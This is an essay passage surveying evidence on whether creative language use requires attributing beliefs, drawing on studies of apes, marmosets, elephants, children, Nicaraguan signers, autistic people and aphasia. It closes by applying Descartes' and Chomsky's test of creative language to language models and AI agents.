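Apes come closer than vervets to adjusting their signals to what others know. Zuberbühler describes experiments in which wild chimpanzees came across model snakes and gave more alert calls when their companions didn't know about the snake than when they did. Such a difference would favour a second-order reading of an alarm call. Cheney and Seyfarth looked for it in monkeys but did not find it.

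Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested this more directly with three bonobos, including Kanzi. According to Mongabay, a bonobo watched someone hide a treat under one of several cups. The bonobo's human partner sometimes saw where it went and sometimes didn't, and the bonobo got the treat only if the partner chose the right cup. There were 24 trials of each kind. Slashdot's *Bonobos Can Tell When They Know Something You Don't* reports that the bonobos pointed in about 20 per cent more trials when their partner hadn't seen where the treat went, and were on average 1.5 seconds quicker.

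Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, replies that the bonobos could have learned to do this from rewards. During practice, the partner had always seen the treat and handed it over whether or not the bonobo pointed. The trials with an informed partner were almost the same, so the bonobos had already learned that they didn't need to point. But when a screen had hidden the treat from the partner, a bonobo that didn't point got it only a third of the time. An animal could learn to point when there is a screen without thinking about what the partner knows.

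Tauzin and his colleagues had earlier tested apes and human infants on a task neither had practised. Both could change how they pointed, but only the infants did so in a way that gave an ignorant partner more useful information. Tauzin concludes that perhaps only humans adjust their communication to what a partner knows.

Royka and Santos (2025) give a different reply in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*. They accept that bonobos act to influence what others do, but doubt that the bonobos represent anyone as ignorant. If bonobos track awareness relations, one might register when an informed partner is aware of the treat, and point whenever it doesn't register such awareness. Either failing to represent the partner as knowing or representing them as not knowing would make the bonobo point at the right times, but the first is less demanding.

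Tauzin's objection is the easier one to test. Researchers could put apes in a new situation where a partner might not see the treat being hidden, with no practice and no rewards until the end. If the apes still pointed more for the ignorant partner on the first trial, past rewards for pointing in that situation couldn't explain it. Neither result would show that bonobos attribute false beliefs, because a partner who hasn't seen the treat may have no particular belief about where it is.

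### Combined calls and possible names

Some recent work challenges the claim that animals lack syntax and new words, but does not test whether they have a theory of mind. Mélissa Berthet and her colleagues (2025) recorded 700 calls and call combinations from wild bonobos, and for each noted more than 300 features of the situation, such as what the caller was doing and what happened next. They estimated each call's meaning from the situations in which it occurred, then checked whether a combination's meaning was related to the meanings of its parts.

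Four combinations passed, and in three of them one call seemed to modify the meaning of the other instead of just adding its own. English has the same contrast. A tall cook is both tall and a cook, but a bad cook is bad at cooking, not necessarily bad as a person.

In Ivory Coast, Cédric Girard-Buttoz and colleagues (2025) studied more than 4,000 utterances from 53 wild chimpanzees and compared 16 two-call combinations with the same calls given alone. Some combinations carried the meanings of both calls. Others seemed to mean something new. For example, combining a call linked to resting with one linked to friendly contact was associated with making a nest.

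If these analyses are right, apes have rudimentary syntax. But the analyses don't show that apes are fully productive, because a chimpanzee with 16 combinations may have learned each one separately. To show full productivity, researchers would need to find apes that used or understood a combination they had never encountered. The results are consistent with Cheney and Seyfarth's hypothesis if apes have some theory of mind, as the snake experiments suggest.

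Marmosets, which are small South American monkeys, use name-like calls for each other, though Cheney and Seyfarth had said there was no evidence that monkeys ever give each other names. Guy Oren and his colleagues (2024) took ten marmosets from three family groups, put pairs of them on either side of a barrier, and recorded the loud calls they exchanged. A computer could tell from the sound of a call which monkey the caller was addressing, and marmosets responded more reliably to calls addressed to them. Members of a family used similar calls for the same individual, even when they weren't related by blood, which suggests that they learned the calls from each other.

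Michael Pardo and his colleagues (2024) found something similar in African elephants. They analysed 469 low rumbles from 101 callers to 117 receivers. A computer model identified the right receiver for 27.5 per cent of the calls, compared with about 8 per cent for a control with no real information about the receiver. They also played recordings to 17 elephants, which were quicker to approach the loudspeaker and call back if the rumble had originally been addressed to them. It is less clear whether different elephants use the same name for the same individual.

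A new animal in the group would need a new name, and the first animal to use it would be coining a word. So these species might provide real cases of innovative use. But nobody has recorded how a name begins or how the animal it names learns to understand it. If a mother repeats a particular rumble whenever she approaches her calf, the calf could learn by association that the rumble concerns it, just as Stanley learned "kipepeo".

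### Where the animals belong

None of these animals clearly belongs in the top right cell of the two-by-two table, which is for creatures that use language creatively but don't attribute beliefs.

| Animal | Creative use of signals | Attribution of beliefs | Cell in the two-by-two table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vervet monkeys | None known | Not shown | Bottom right, provisionally |
| Rhesus macaques | None known | Mostly negative evidence | Bottom right, probably |
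| Chimpanzees and bonobos | Some call combinations, disputed coinages by trained apes | Positive but disputed evidence | Bottom left, if that evidence holds up |
| Marmosets and elephants | Name-like calls of unknown origin | Not tested in these studies | None yet |

Vervets give calls that others can use to tell one danger from another, and nobody has found any sign that they think about what others believe. On the present evidence, then, animals can use meaningful signals without attributing beliefs. But vervets don't show that creative language is possible without belief attribution, because their calls aren't creative in any of the three senses. They don't build new messages from known parts, coin calls for new things, or call about absent leopards. This fits Cheney and Seyfarth's hypothesis but supports it only weakly, since vervets would be just as silent about butterflies if their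 only problem were poor control of their voices.

Apes are more relevant to the converse claim, that any creature that attributes beliefs will use language creatively. If apes do track false beliefs, they do so without anything like human language, which would count against both that claim and Davidson's view that the concept of belief requires language. Someone could still defend Davidson by saying that the apes only follow a rule about where people search.

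Marmosets and elephants are the most likely of these animals to end up in the top right cell. To put one there, researchers would have to record a new name from its first use, show that the animal it named understood it without long repetition, and find that the same animals fail a false-belief test that gives them a fair chance of passing.

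## What children, autistic people and signers of a new language show

Creative language is common in people, unlike in animals, but it is hard to find people who can't attribute beliefs. Young children, some deaf adults and some autistic people are the most likely human counterexamples to the claim that creative language requires belief attribution, because they fail false-belief tests but talk or sign in ways that look creative.

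### Words that two-year-olds make up

Children begin coining words at about two. *The Young Word Maker* (Eve Clark, 1982) describes new verbs that young children made from nouns, much as Ed made one from "teapot". A two-year-old who wanted some cheese weighed said, "You have to scale it." Another child, putting crackers in a bowl of soup, said, "I'm crackering my soup." Children also join nouns together, for instance by calling a gardener a "plant-man".

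Most of them won't pass a spoken false-belief test for another two years. Geren, Snedeker and Shafto (2017) call the improvement between the ages of three and four on the test with Maxi and his chocolate robust and highly replicable. The delay can be much longer. Moore reports that Samoans regard other people's minds as opaque and avoid talking about them. Most Samoan children don't pass until they are eight, and a third of those aged ten to twelve still do badly, although they have been talking for most of their lives.

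A verb like "crackering" is productive, because English has a pattern for turning nouns into verbs, and it is also a modest case of innovative use. But it requires less of speaker and hearer than "to teapot" does, because the crackers and the soup are on the table. The child who said "scale" may also not have known that English already has a verb for weighing things, and if so, she wasn't relying on her mother to work out an unusual sense. Her mother, who can attribute beliefs, still worked it out. So children's coinages are evidence mainly against the claim that speakers must attribute beliefs, and much weaker evidence against the same claim about hearers.

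Children can interpret some new words too. *Compound Nouns and Category Structure in Young Children* (Clark, Gelman and Lane, 1985) reports that by about three, most children who hear a new compound like "apple-knife" know that it means a kind of knife. They can get this from the rule that the last noun in an English compound names the kind of thing, so this is good evidence that children can apply a rule productively to new words, but not that they can work out a meaning that no rule supplies.

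None of this evidence counts against a Gricean account that requires speakers and hearers to attribute only goals and attention. *Tracking speakers' false beliefs* describes an experiment similar to the one with the toy barn, in which even 18-month-olds could tell which object was the "gazzer" from whether an adult rejected it or looked pleased with it. Bettle and Rosati add that infants attribute goals within their first year, and that infants who follow other people's gaze more readily tend to have larger vocabularies later. The two-year-old who wants her cheese "scaled" therefore probably understands a good deal about what other people want and what they are looking at.

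### Do infants already track false beliefs?

A stricter Gricean can say that children attribute beliefs all along and that the spoken test fails to detect this. That view became a serious possibility in 2005, when Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds seem to expect people to act on false beliefs.

Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) describe two versions of the experiment. In the first, a toy moved from a green box to a yellow box while a woman was away. When she came back, the infants looked longer if she reached into the yellow box, where the toy really was. In the second, she saw the toy go into the yellow box, but it returned to the green one after she left. This time the infants looked longer if she reached into the green box. In both versions they seemed surprised that she knew where the toy was without having seen it move there, and a preference for one colour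 can't explain both results.

Three-year-olds might still fail the spoken test because the question confuses them, or because they can't help saying where the chocolate is. Moore mentions a version with simpler questions that three-year-olds passed, and Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016) reported that two-and-a-half-year-olds answered correctly when the task was less demanding. If these children are attributing beliefs, many of Clark's young word makers are not counterexamples to the claim that creative language requires a theory of mind.

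But other researchers have failed to replicate several of the infant results, and Moore quotes Rakoczy and Behne's description of the findings as "complex, confusing and puzzling". The largest attempt to clear this up is ManyBabies 2, a collaboration that includes both Baillargeon and people who doubt her interpretation. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports its first main results. The team recorded where 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults looked as they waited to see what someone would do. The adults looked in different places depending on whether the person knew the relevant fact. The toddlers didn't show the predicted difference, though toddlers in the pilot studies did anticipate actions from a person's goal.

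ManyBabies 2 measured where toddlers looked in advance, while the 2005 experiment measured how long they looked afterwards. It also tested ignorance rather than false belief, so it is not a failed replication. Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether the toddlers lacked the ability or the task failed to bring it out. Still, telling knowledge from ignorance ought to be easier than tracking false beliefs, and more than 500 toddlers showed no clear sign of doing it. That makes it hard to be confident that toddlers of this age track false beliefs.

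*Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025), a thesis by a member of the same collaboration, reports a more encouraging result from a study that tracked where children looked. The 27-month-olds favoured a speaker who said "know" over one who said "think". They may understand, to some degree, that one speaker is better informed than the other. Or they may have learned that what people say they "know" usually turns out to be true, which doesn't require a concept of belief.

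Even a reliable result with infants might not reflect the ability that four-year-olds show. Moore cites brain-imaging studies of three- and four-year-olds by Charlotte Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues, in which tests based on looking and tests based on answering questions engaged different regions. Two-year-olds clearly coin words, but nobody knows whether they attribute beliefs, so they can't yet settle whether creative language requires a theory of mind.

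### A language made by its first users

Adults who fail theory-of-mind tests are better evidence than children who fail them, since adults have had many years to develop the ability. The best-known cases are deaf people in Nicaragua.

A newly expanded centre for special education in Managua brought many deaf children together in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Their teachers tried to teach them spoken Spanish and lip-reading, with little success. But the children gestured to each other, and their gestures grew into Nicaraguan Sign Language. The pupils who began it, whom researchers call the first cohort, had no fluent signers to learn from. The second cohort learned the language from the first and made it more complex, while the older signers mostly kept their simpler form.

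The first children to sign a new language are a very strong example of innovative use. When they began signing to each other, most of their signs had no agreed meaning, yet classmates understood them well enough for the signs to spread. Many signs probably looked like what they stood for, which would have helped. The first cohort could also combine signs into new messages, so their language was productive, though less so than that of younger signers.

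Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, asked whether language helps people understand false beliefs or whether they would come to understand them anyway, only later. Beginning in 2001, they tested adults from the first cohort and adolescents and young adults from the second. All of them had joined the signing community before they were six. The researchers had them describe short videos about people's beliefs and desires to see which signs for mental states they used.

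They then did a false-belief test that needed very little language. In one of its picture stories, described in Scientific American, a boy moves a toy while his friend is out of the room. The participant completes the story by choosing a picture of the friend looking for the toy in either the old place or the new one.

Tager-Flusberg (2011), in *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind*, reports that the only signers who passed false-belief tasks were in the second cohort and used signs for mental states, particularly thinking and knowing. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, describe a less stark difference, with first-cohort signers using fewer verbs for mental states and passing less often.

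When Pyers and Senghas returned two years later, many of the older signers had learned more signs for mental states, apparently from younger people. According to Tager-Flusberg, they could now pass the test. Gagne and Coppola again make a weaker claim, that the older signers improved, but not to a perfect score and not on every type of false-belief task. The weaker claim is safer because Gagne and Coppola tested five signers from this cohort whom Pyers had tested ten years earlier with a different task, and those five had not improved at all.

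The same people improved over two years as their language changed, which makes it harder to explain the cohort difference by upbringing alone. Other research also supports a role for language. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* points out that deaf children with delayed language are late to pass even tests that use as few words as possible, so the wording of the test can't fully explain the delay. In an experiment that Moore describes, Lohmann and Tomasello showed three-year-olds deceptive objects, such as an eraser that looked like a car. The children did better on a later false-belief test if the adult had talked about the object using sentences with embedded clauses, or had otherwise expressed conflicting views of it.

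If the older signers really couldn't attribute false beliefs, they are the strongest human evidence against the claim that creative language requires belief attribution. They had helped create a language as children and had used it for about twenty years. On this reading, they never had belief attribution, unlike an adult who loses it through a brain injury after learning to talk.

### Adults who share a language with nobody

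Gagne and Coppola tested four Nicaraguan homesigners, deaf people aged 26 to 35 who had never learned a spoken or signed language. Each had grown up in a hearing family and developed their own system of gestures to communicate with relatives and friends. Such systems have some grammatical structure, including a way of marking the subject of a sentence.

The researchers compared the homesigners with six members of the first cohort and eight hearing Spanish speakers who had spent little or no time in school. They first tested whether participants could tell what another person sees. They placed a picture of a cat back to back with a picture of a cap and asked each participant which one the experimenter could see. They then put a toy truck or a mug on a turntable and asked which of four photographs showed how it looked from the experimenter's side.

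In the next task, the experimenter took an instant photograph of a toy duck on a chair and laid it face down. She replaced the duck with a truck and asked what the photograph would show. Like a false-belief test, this task requires keeping in mind a representation that no longer matches the world, but the representation is a photograph rather than a person's belief.

In the false-belief tests, the participants first made the mistakes themselves. They chose the best of three plates, holding one, two and four cookies, and found the four cookies were fake. They also matched a matchbox to a candle or some cigarettes, then opened it and found a key. Then someone who hadn't seen the game came in, and the participants earned money for predicting what the newcomer would choose.

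| Task | Homesigners | First cohort | Hearing Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What another person sees | All correct | All correct | All correct |
| How an object looks to another person | Above chance | Above chance | Above chance |
| What the old photograph shows | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
| False belief about the cookies | 0 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| False belief about the matchbox | 0 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 8 |

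The homesigners predicted that the newcomer would choose the two real cookies and match the matchbox to a lock, as if the newcomer knew what they knew. Nobody would pair a matchbox with a lock from its appearance, so the homesigners had remembered what was inside rather than guessed.

But there were only four of them, and seven of the fourteen others passed at least one of the two false-belief tasks. If group membership made no difference, four people picked at random from the eighteen would all fail both tasks about one time in nine.

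The homesigners are also a less clear case of innovative use than the first cohort. They invented gestures and used them all their lives, but their relatives only partly share these systems, and it is uncertain how often the relatives understood a new gesture without long repetition.

### What a failed test leaves open

The hearing Spanish speakers' results are the most awkward for anyone who relies on these tests. Four of the eight adults failed the cookie test, although they had spoken an established language, with words for thinking and believing, since birth. Gagne and Coppola suggest that people who spend their lives among familiar people have less need to practise reasoning about what others believe. That may be true, but it is hard to believe that these four adults didn't know that others could be mistaken. If they did know, a deaf signer who fails the same test may know this too.

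Deaf participants may also have answered as they did because they expected a hearing researcher to know about the fake cookies. Gagne and Coppola note that deaf people constantly find that hearing people know things they don't, such as that someone is running down the hall. Participants who reasoned this way were thinking about what the researcher knew, but got it wrong.

Tager-Flusberg objects more generally, and rightly, that failing one kind of task doesn't show that a person lacks theory of mind. She thinks the older signers would probably have looked in the right place on a test that tracks eye movements, but nobody had tried this when she wrote. Given later problems with such tests in infants, a good result would be less decisive now than it would have seemed in 2011.

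The homesigners understood what others saw, and Gagne and Coppola say that they readily understood pointing and communicative intent. A Gricean who requires only an understanding of goals and attention can accept every result in the table. The turntable result suggests that people without a conventional language can do slightly more than Moore expects, since he thinks language made it possible to reason about how things look to others.

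So the Nicaraguan evidence counts against the claim about beliefs, though the tests may not have measured what they were supposed to. It isn't evidence against the claim about goals and attention. No one tested how well the older signers understood a new sign when they knew something the person using it didn't, as Ann did after talking to Max's sister. An adult who can't attribute false beliefs might help to invent a language and still misunderstand people in that situation.

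### Metaphor and irony in autism

Many autistic children fail false-belief tests at ages when most other children pass, which led psychologists in the 1980s to suggest that autism involves an impaired theory of mind. The psychologist Francesca Happé realized that, if so, studying autistic people could test Sperber and Wilson's relevance theory.

Happé (1993), in *Communicative Competence and Theory of Mind in Autism*, derived different predictions for similes, metaphors and irony. A hearer can understand "she is like a swan" as a literal comparison. If someone says of a dancer "she is a swan", the hearer has to realise that the words only loosely express what the speaker thinks. If the speaker says this just after the dancer has fallen over, the hearer has to think about a thought about a thought, by realising that the speaker is mocking a thought someone else might have had.

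She divided autistic participants into three small groups. The first failed the standard false-belief tests, the second passed them, and the third also passed harder tests about what one person thinks another person thinks. The results fitted the theory well. The first group could complete similes but had trouble with metaphors, and only the third group did well with irony.

But people who do well on false-belief tests also tend to know more words and understand more complicated sentences. In *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Metaphor*, Norbury (2005) studied children with language impairments, autism or both. Their knowledge of word meanings predicted how well they understood metaphors, and passing a false-belief test did not ensure that they understood them. In *Figurative Language Comprehension in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Kalandadze and colleagues (2018) combined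 many studies and found that autistic people overall understood figurative language less well than non-autistic people. The difference was small, and no longer statistically significant, when the two groups had similar language ability.

Language may also affect how well people understand irony. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study in which deaf young adults who rated their own spoken language more highly were better at understanding sarcasm. But the test was probably in writing, so it may also have measured reading ability.

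These studies tested comprehension, and many of the metaphors were familiar ones that participants could have learned like any other expression, so they provide little evidence about innovative use. Happé's result for irony is still the more convincing half of her study, because it is hard to see how anyone could recognise mockery from word meanings alone. But a listener might sometimes recognise it by noticing that the remark is obviously false and the speaker's tone is odd.

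### Words with a private history

Autistic people also coin words. In *Irrelevant and Metaphorical Language in Early Infantile Autism*, the psychiatrist Leo Kanner (1946) described a boy named Paul. When Paul was two, his mother dropped a saucepan while reciting "Peter, Peter, pumpkin eater" to him. From then on he said "Peter eater" whenever he saw something like a saucepan.

This is close to "teapot". The phrase gets its meaning from one event, so only someone who knows about the event, such as Paul's mother, can understand it. Ed would tell a stranger about Max's habit before using the verb, but nothing suggests that Paul did anything similar. Paul seems to have spoken as Ed would if Ed relied on memory alone, with the saucepan reminding Paul of the rhyme. Kanner was writing decades before anyone devised a false-belief test, so this single anecdote can't show that a person who is unable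 to attribute beliefs can coin words. It does show that the simple description of Ed's behaviour isn't just a philosopher's invention.

Later studies are more systematic. Volden and Lord (1991), in *Neologisms and Idiosyncratic Language in Autistic Speakers*, found that autistic children used more invented words and odd phrases than the comparison children did. Many of these expressions puzzle listeners, and a word that nobody understands isn't innovative use in the full sense. Kasirer and Mashal (2014), in *Verbal Creativity in Autism*, found that autistic adults, when asked to make up metaphors, produced more original ones than other adults did. But these were able adults, and there is no reason to assume they couldn't attribute beliefs.

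To place an autistic speaker in the top right cell of the two-by-two table, a researcher would have to show that listeners understand the speaker's coinages and that the speaker can't attribute beliefs. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, give reasons to doubt that existing tests can show the second. They argue that the classic findings often fail to replicate, that the tests depend heavily on language, and that different tests of theory of mind correlate poorly with each other.

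Tager-Flusberg is also wary of the tests, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. She observes that autistic children who have mastered sentences like "Fred thought that Mary was sleeping" are more likely to pass, and suspects that some are working through the logic of the task without grasping what a belief is. She cites an experiment in which autistic people who passed the spoken test didn't look ahead to where a mistaken person would search. That evidence is now weaker, because researchers have sometimes failed to find such looks in non-autistic adults. Zimmer looked for differences in the brain between 30 autistic and 30 non-autistic adults. She expected regions associated with theory of mind to respond predictively in the non-autistic group, but found no such response in either group. The two groups did differ in one complicated scene.

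Both criticisms make autism a poor source of counterexamples. If the tests underestimate autistic people, those who fail may still attribute beliefs, and if Tager-Flusberg is right, some who pass may not. Autistic people also differ so much from one another that we couldn't tell from a group average which of them coined the words.

### Understanding beliefs without sentences

Some people with brain injuries show the reverse pattern. Varley and Siegal (2000), in *Evidence for Cognition without Grammar*, tested a man with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. He understood many single words, but he could hardly produce a sentence and couldn't use grammar to tell who had done what to whom. He still passed false-belief tests that the researchers had adapted for him. Like Moore's stroke patient, he shows that an adult can attribute beliefs without working grammar.

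This man had lost productivity, but not necessarily innovative use, which doesn't require grammar. He had also spoken normally for most of his life, so his case can't show whether someone who had never had language could come to understand false beliefs. The evidence from homesigners suggests that this would at least be difficult.

Brain imaging points to a similar separation between language and theory of mind in healthy adults. Shain and colleagues (2023), in *No Evidence of Theory of Mind Reasoning in the Human Language Network*, scanned 151 people. The brain regions that process language responded more strongly to written stories about false beliefs than to comparison stories, but most of this difference came from how the stories were worded. The regions showed no such difference when people did a theory-of-mind task without words.

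Separate brain regions may still work together. Paunov, Blank and Fedorenko (2019), in *Functionally Distinct Language and Theory of Mind Networks Are Synchronized at Rest and during Language Comprehension*, found that activity in the language and theory of mind regions rises and falls together to some extent, though less closely than activity within either set. A hearer could therefore use the language regions to recognise "teapot" as a verb and the theory of mind regions to consider what Ed knows about Max. She could also rely on only the language regions and her memory, as a naively optimistic Ann would.

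## Descartes' and Chomsky's test of creative language, applied to language models

A person can coin a verb without saying it to anyone. Suppose Ed thinks to himself that Max has tried to teapot a policeman, and never mentions it. Clark's account doesn't cover this case, because it concerns what a speaker expects a hearer to work out. But for Chomsky, Ed has used language creatively. In a phrase that Asoulin quotes, Chomsky calls language "a general instrument of thought and self-expression" and not just a device for reporting, requesting and commanding. If he is right, Ann's beliefs affect whether she would understand Ed's verb, but not whether his use of it is creative.

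### Descartes' test and Cordemoy's addition

In his *Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes asks how anyone could tell a person from a machine that looked and moved like one. He accepts that a machine could utter words, even in response to what people do to it, such as a cry of pain when touched in a certain place. But he thinks no machine could arrange words in different ways to reply sensibly to whatever people say to it, as even the dullest person can. Descartes believed that nature worked through parts pushing on other parts, as in a clock. He couldn't see how a finite set of parts could produce an unlimited range of suitable replies, so he took such replies as a sign of a mind.

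Géraud de Cordemoy, a follower of Descartes, described in 1668 what would convince him that another body had a mind. Its signs would fit the signs he had made to express his thoughts, without having any fixed connection with its own state. They would also give him new ideas about something he was already thinking of. A neighbour would do this if she heard him wonder why his well was dry and suggested that the new mill had diverted the stream, whereas an echo would only repeat his words.

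Alan Turing's test also relies on conversation, but Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with whether a machine could pass for a person. Descartes, by contrast, meant his test to detect a property that is really there, which is why Chomsky compares it to a litmus test for acid.

According to Carchidi, Chomsky treats creative speech less as a test for minds than as a fact about human freedom that any theory of language must be consistent with.

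### Why the three conditions must hold together

On Chomsky's account, speech is creative if it is unbounded, free of stimulus control and appropriate to the situation. Simple devices and limited speakers can meet some of these conditions:

| Speaker or device | Unbounded | Free of stimulus control | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentence generator | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smoke alarm | No | No | Yes |
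| Traveller who knows thirty phrases of the local language | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary speaker | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Smoke causes the alarm to respond appropriately, and the generator produces its sentences by chance. Chomsky argues that neither explanation works for a person, because what she says fits her situation even though nothing around her seems to determine it. The philosopher John Collins writes that it is as if the speaker has "harnessed randomness".

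Chomsky's case for freedom from stimulus control comes from his 1959 review of a book by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Skinner held that features of a speaker's surroundings control what she says. If a woman looks at a red chair and says "red", a follower of Skinner will name the colour as the stimulus, and if she says "chair", he will name the object. But he can't identify the stimulus until she has spoken, so his theory doesn't predict what she will say.

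### The mechanism and the mystery

Chomsky divides the subject into a part he thinks science can explain and a part it perhaps can't. In 1937 Turing showed that one machine with a finite description could compute any computable sequence. This gave linguists a way to describe how a finite brain can produce sentences without limit. For example, if a rule allows a phrase for a place to contain another phrase for a place, a speaker can talk about the hole in the tree, the hole in the tree in the glade, the hole in the tree in the glade by the stream, and so on. Chomsky studies knowledge of such rules, which he calls competence.

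Competence doesn't explain why a woman who could say any of these things mentions the stream and not the glade. Chomsky calls this a mystery, meaning a question that human minds may be unable to answer. He sees no reason why human intelligence, as a product of biology, should be able to understand everything, and he doesn't infer that a soul is responsible.

Asoulin argues more modestly that nobody can build a fruitful science by listing the causes of speech, because people say such varied things in such varied situations. He doesn't deny that speech has causes in the world or in the speaker, which makes his claim easier to defend than the claim that it has none. But past failure to find a theory is weak evidence that nobody ever will.

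The linguist Mark Baker went further in 2007, arguing that judging whether a remark is appropriate takes abduction, or inference to the best explanation, and that abduction may be beyond any computer program. He thought this would explain why no program had reproduced the creative use of language. His argument looks weaker now that chatbots routinely give appropriate replies to vague and allusive remarks, unless those replies are appropriate only in some lesser sense.

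### Whose thoughts make a remark appropriate?

Chomsky remarks that appropriate speech evokes thoughts in others that correspond to the speaker's own. This correspondence doesn't have to involve theory of mind, though it may seem to. For example, Ed and a naively optimistic Ann can both remember Max's habit without either thinking about the other's thoughts.

So attributing beliefs to others isn't part of what Chomsky means by appropriateness, though it may be one way to speak appropriately when speaker and hearer know different things, as with Max's sister.

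The test is harder to apply to private speech. When Ed talks to himself in the bath, nobody else is there whose thoughts could correspond to his. Chomsky could say that others would have found the remark appropriate if they had heard it and known what Ed knew. That seems reasonable, and it means that a remark can be creative without an audience, whose reaction is only a way of judging whether it is.

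The definition does require the speaker to have thoughts. If a chatbot has none, nothing in it can correspond to what its readers think, however well its words fit. Judges who rated its replies as appropriate would then have tested only half of the condition.

### Carchidi's verdict

Carchidi applied the three conditions to language models in 2024, when many researchers were relying on a different distinction. Kyle Mahowald and colleagues separate formal linguistic competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities, from functional linguistic competence, the ability to use language in real situations. They argued that models had largely acquired the first but not the second. They held that functional competence also requires reasoning, world knowledge and other abilities that the human brain keeps fairly separate from language. They suggested that developers could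 build separate modules for these abilities into models, or that the modules might emerge in training.

Carchidi thinks this understates the difficulty. A model with better reasoning and more knowledge might give more accurate answers, but it would still be answering because someone had asked. He finds that language models fail all three of Chomsky's conditions, or meet them only in a lesser sense:

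- **Stimulus control.** Their input and their programming control what they do.
- **Unboundedness.** They can combine words without limit, but there is no good reason to think that they express thoughts by doing so.
- **Appropriateness.** Their replies are appropriate only in the sense that they serve a function people have set for them.

### Does the prompt control the reply?

Carchidi argues that stimuli control a language model. When a model receives text, it produces a likely continuation. Unless someone instructs it to, it won't stay silent, change how it chooses words or begin a conversation. Developers often have a model pick the second or third most likely word some of the time, but this randomness doesn't make the model free.

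One objection is that the same may be true of people. If physical causes determine everything a brain does, a person's words are, as the philosopher Georges Rey puts it, "every bit as 'compelled'" as a machine's movements. A 2026 manuscript, *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, replies that this objection assumes what it needs to prove, because nobody has found the stimuli that supposedly determine what people say. Those who look for them repeat Skinner's mistake of naming the stimulus only after the person has spoken. With a language model, the stimulus is the prompt, so anyone can identify it in advance.

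That is true, but someone who knows a prompt is coming can predict only that the model will reply, not what it will say. When a lawyer asks a witness what she saw, we can be almost as sure that the witness will answer, and Chomsky wouldn't conclude that the question controls her words. His objection to Skinner was about predicting what people say, and nobody can predict what a model will say from the prompt alone either; they have to run the model.

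Engineers can still rerun a model, which they can't do with the witness. If they fix all of the model's settings, including its random choices, they should in principle get the same words from the same prompt every time. They can also change one word of the prompt and see what difference it makes. This makes models much easier to study than people, but it doesn't show that people are free. If language can't be creative when it has causes, people's language may well not be creative either. If causes don't rule out creativity, Carchidi needs another reason for saying that models fail.

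Models and people differ less by Asoulin's more modest standard. Engineers can inspect every number inside a model, but they have no law for predicting which sentence a given kind of prompt will produce.

Carchidi's strongest evidence is that the chatbots of 2024 produced text only in reply to a user, whereas Ed can bring up elephants over breakfast for no reason or refuse to discuss Max at all.

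### Agents that work for hours

That description fits less well now that developers have built agents, which are language models that can use tools and take many steps on their own. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, gathers information about a task, acts, checks the results and repeats these steps until the task is finished. Some agents act without a request, using information about their surroundings to anticipate what their users want. For example, a companion robot for an elderly person might speak when its camera detects somebody moving.

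*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* extends Carchidi's verdict to these systems. It cites a catalogue of eighteen designs for agents, all of which serve goals set by people. It also considers Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, agents had written more than 120,000 posts, including some about forming unions and others about a new religion called Crustafarianism. But a person has to register each agent and direct it to post on particular subjects, and the platform then regularly sends it a signal, called a heartbeat, that encourages it to take part.

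"Crustafarianism" looks like a good example of a new word, apparently a blend of "crustacean" and "Rastafarianism". But owners tell their agents what to write about, so it is hard to know how much of the idea came from a person.

The heartbeat determines when an agent posts, so it is a poor explanation of what the agent writes. The owner's instruction explains more, but it explains less and less as the task gets longer. Suppose a manager tells an employee on Monday to sort out the accounts, and on Thursday the employee emails a supplier about a missing invoice. The instruction started the work, but the content of the email comes from what the employee has found since. The same is true of an agent that has spent hours reading files. Calling the first instruction the controlling stimulus at that point stretches the word "stimulus" much as Skinner did.

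So an agent's words may depend on its instructions as loosely as an employee's do. But the employee had goals of her own before the manager spoke to her, and she can decide to ignore the accounts and write to her sister. In the designs in the catalogue, everything an agent does starts from what its users want.

The manuscript also answers the suggestion that developers could free an agent by starting it at random. It argues that acting without a stimulus isn't enough. The agent's behaviour would also have to be purposeful, and other people would have to find it appropriate without treating the agent as an extension of themselves. This standard is fair and follows from Chomsky's requirement that all the conditions be met at once.

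### New sentences and new words

*How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) quotes a leading model from 2011 that wrote of "the wild pasteured with consistent street forests". The phrase was probably new, but it shows that novelty has little value without appropriateness. It also shows how much models have improved since.

In 2023 R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reported that models including GPT-2, released in 2019, produced new sentence structures but also copied some text. Newer models can also copy text, as Duarte and colleagues (2026) showed by prompting them to reproduce passages from books such as the Harry Potter series word for word.

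To measure how much of a model's text is new, researchers need to compare it with the model's training text, which companies guard closely. In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Mark Dingemanse and Christine Cuskley mention court evidence that Meta trained its Llama models on a database of pirated books, which includes thousands of works in linguistics. A fair test of new words needs words that nobody has published, because a model that correctly explains "to porch the newspaper", or even "to teapot a policeman", may have been trained on the linguistics works that made those examples famous.

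*A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* states that, as of July 2025, there was no comprehensive test of how creatively models use language. Scoring words for originality would be a start, but it wouldn't show whether a hearer could understand them. It could also hide how alike a model's answers are. If a million people ask a chatbot to name a new kind of lunchbox and all get the same clever compound, each may find it original even though the chatbot has coined only one word.

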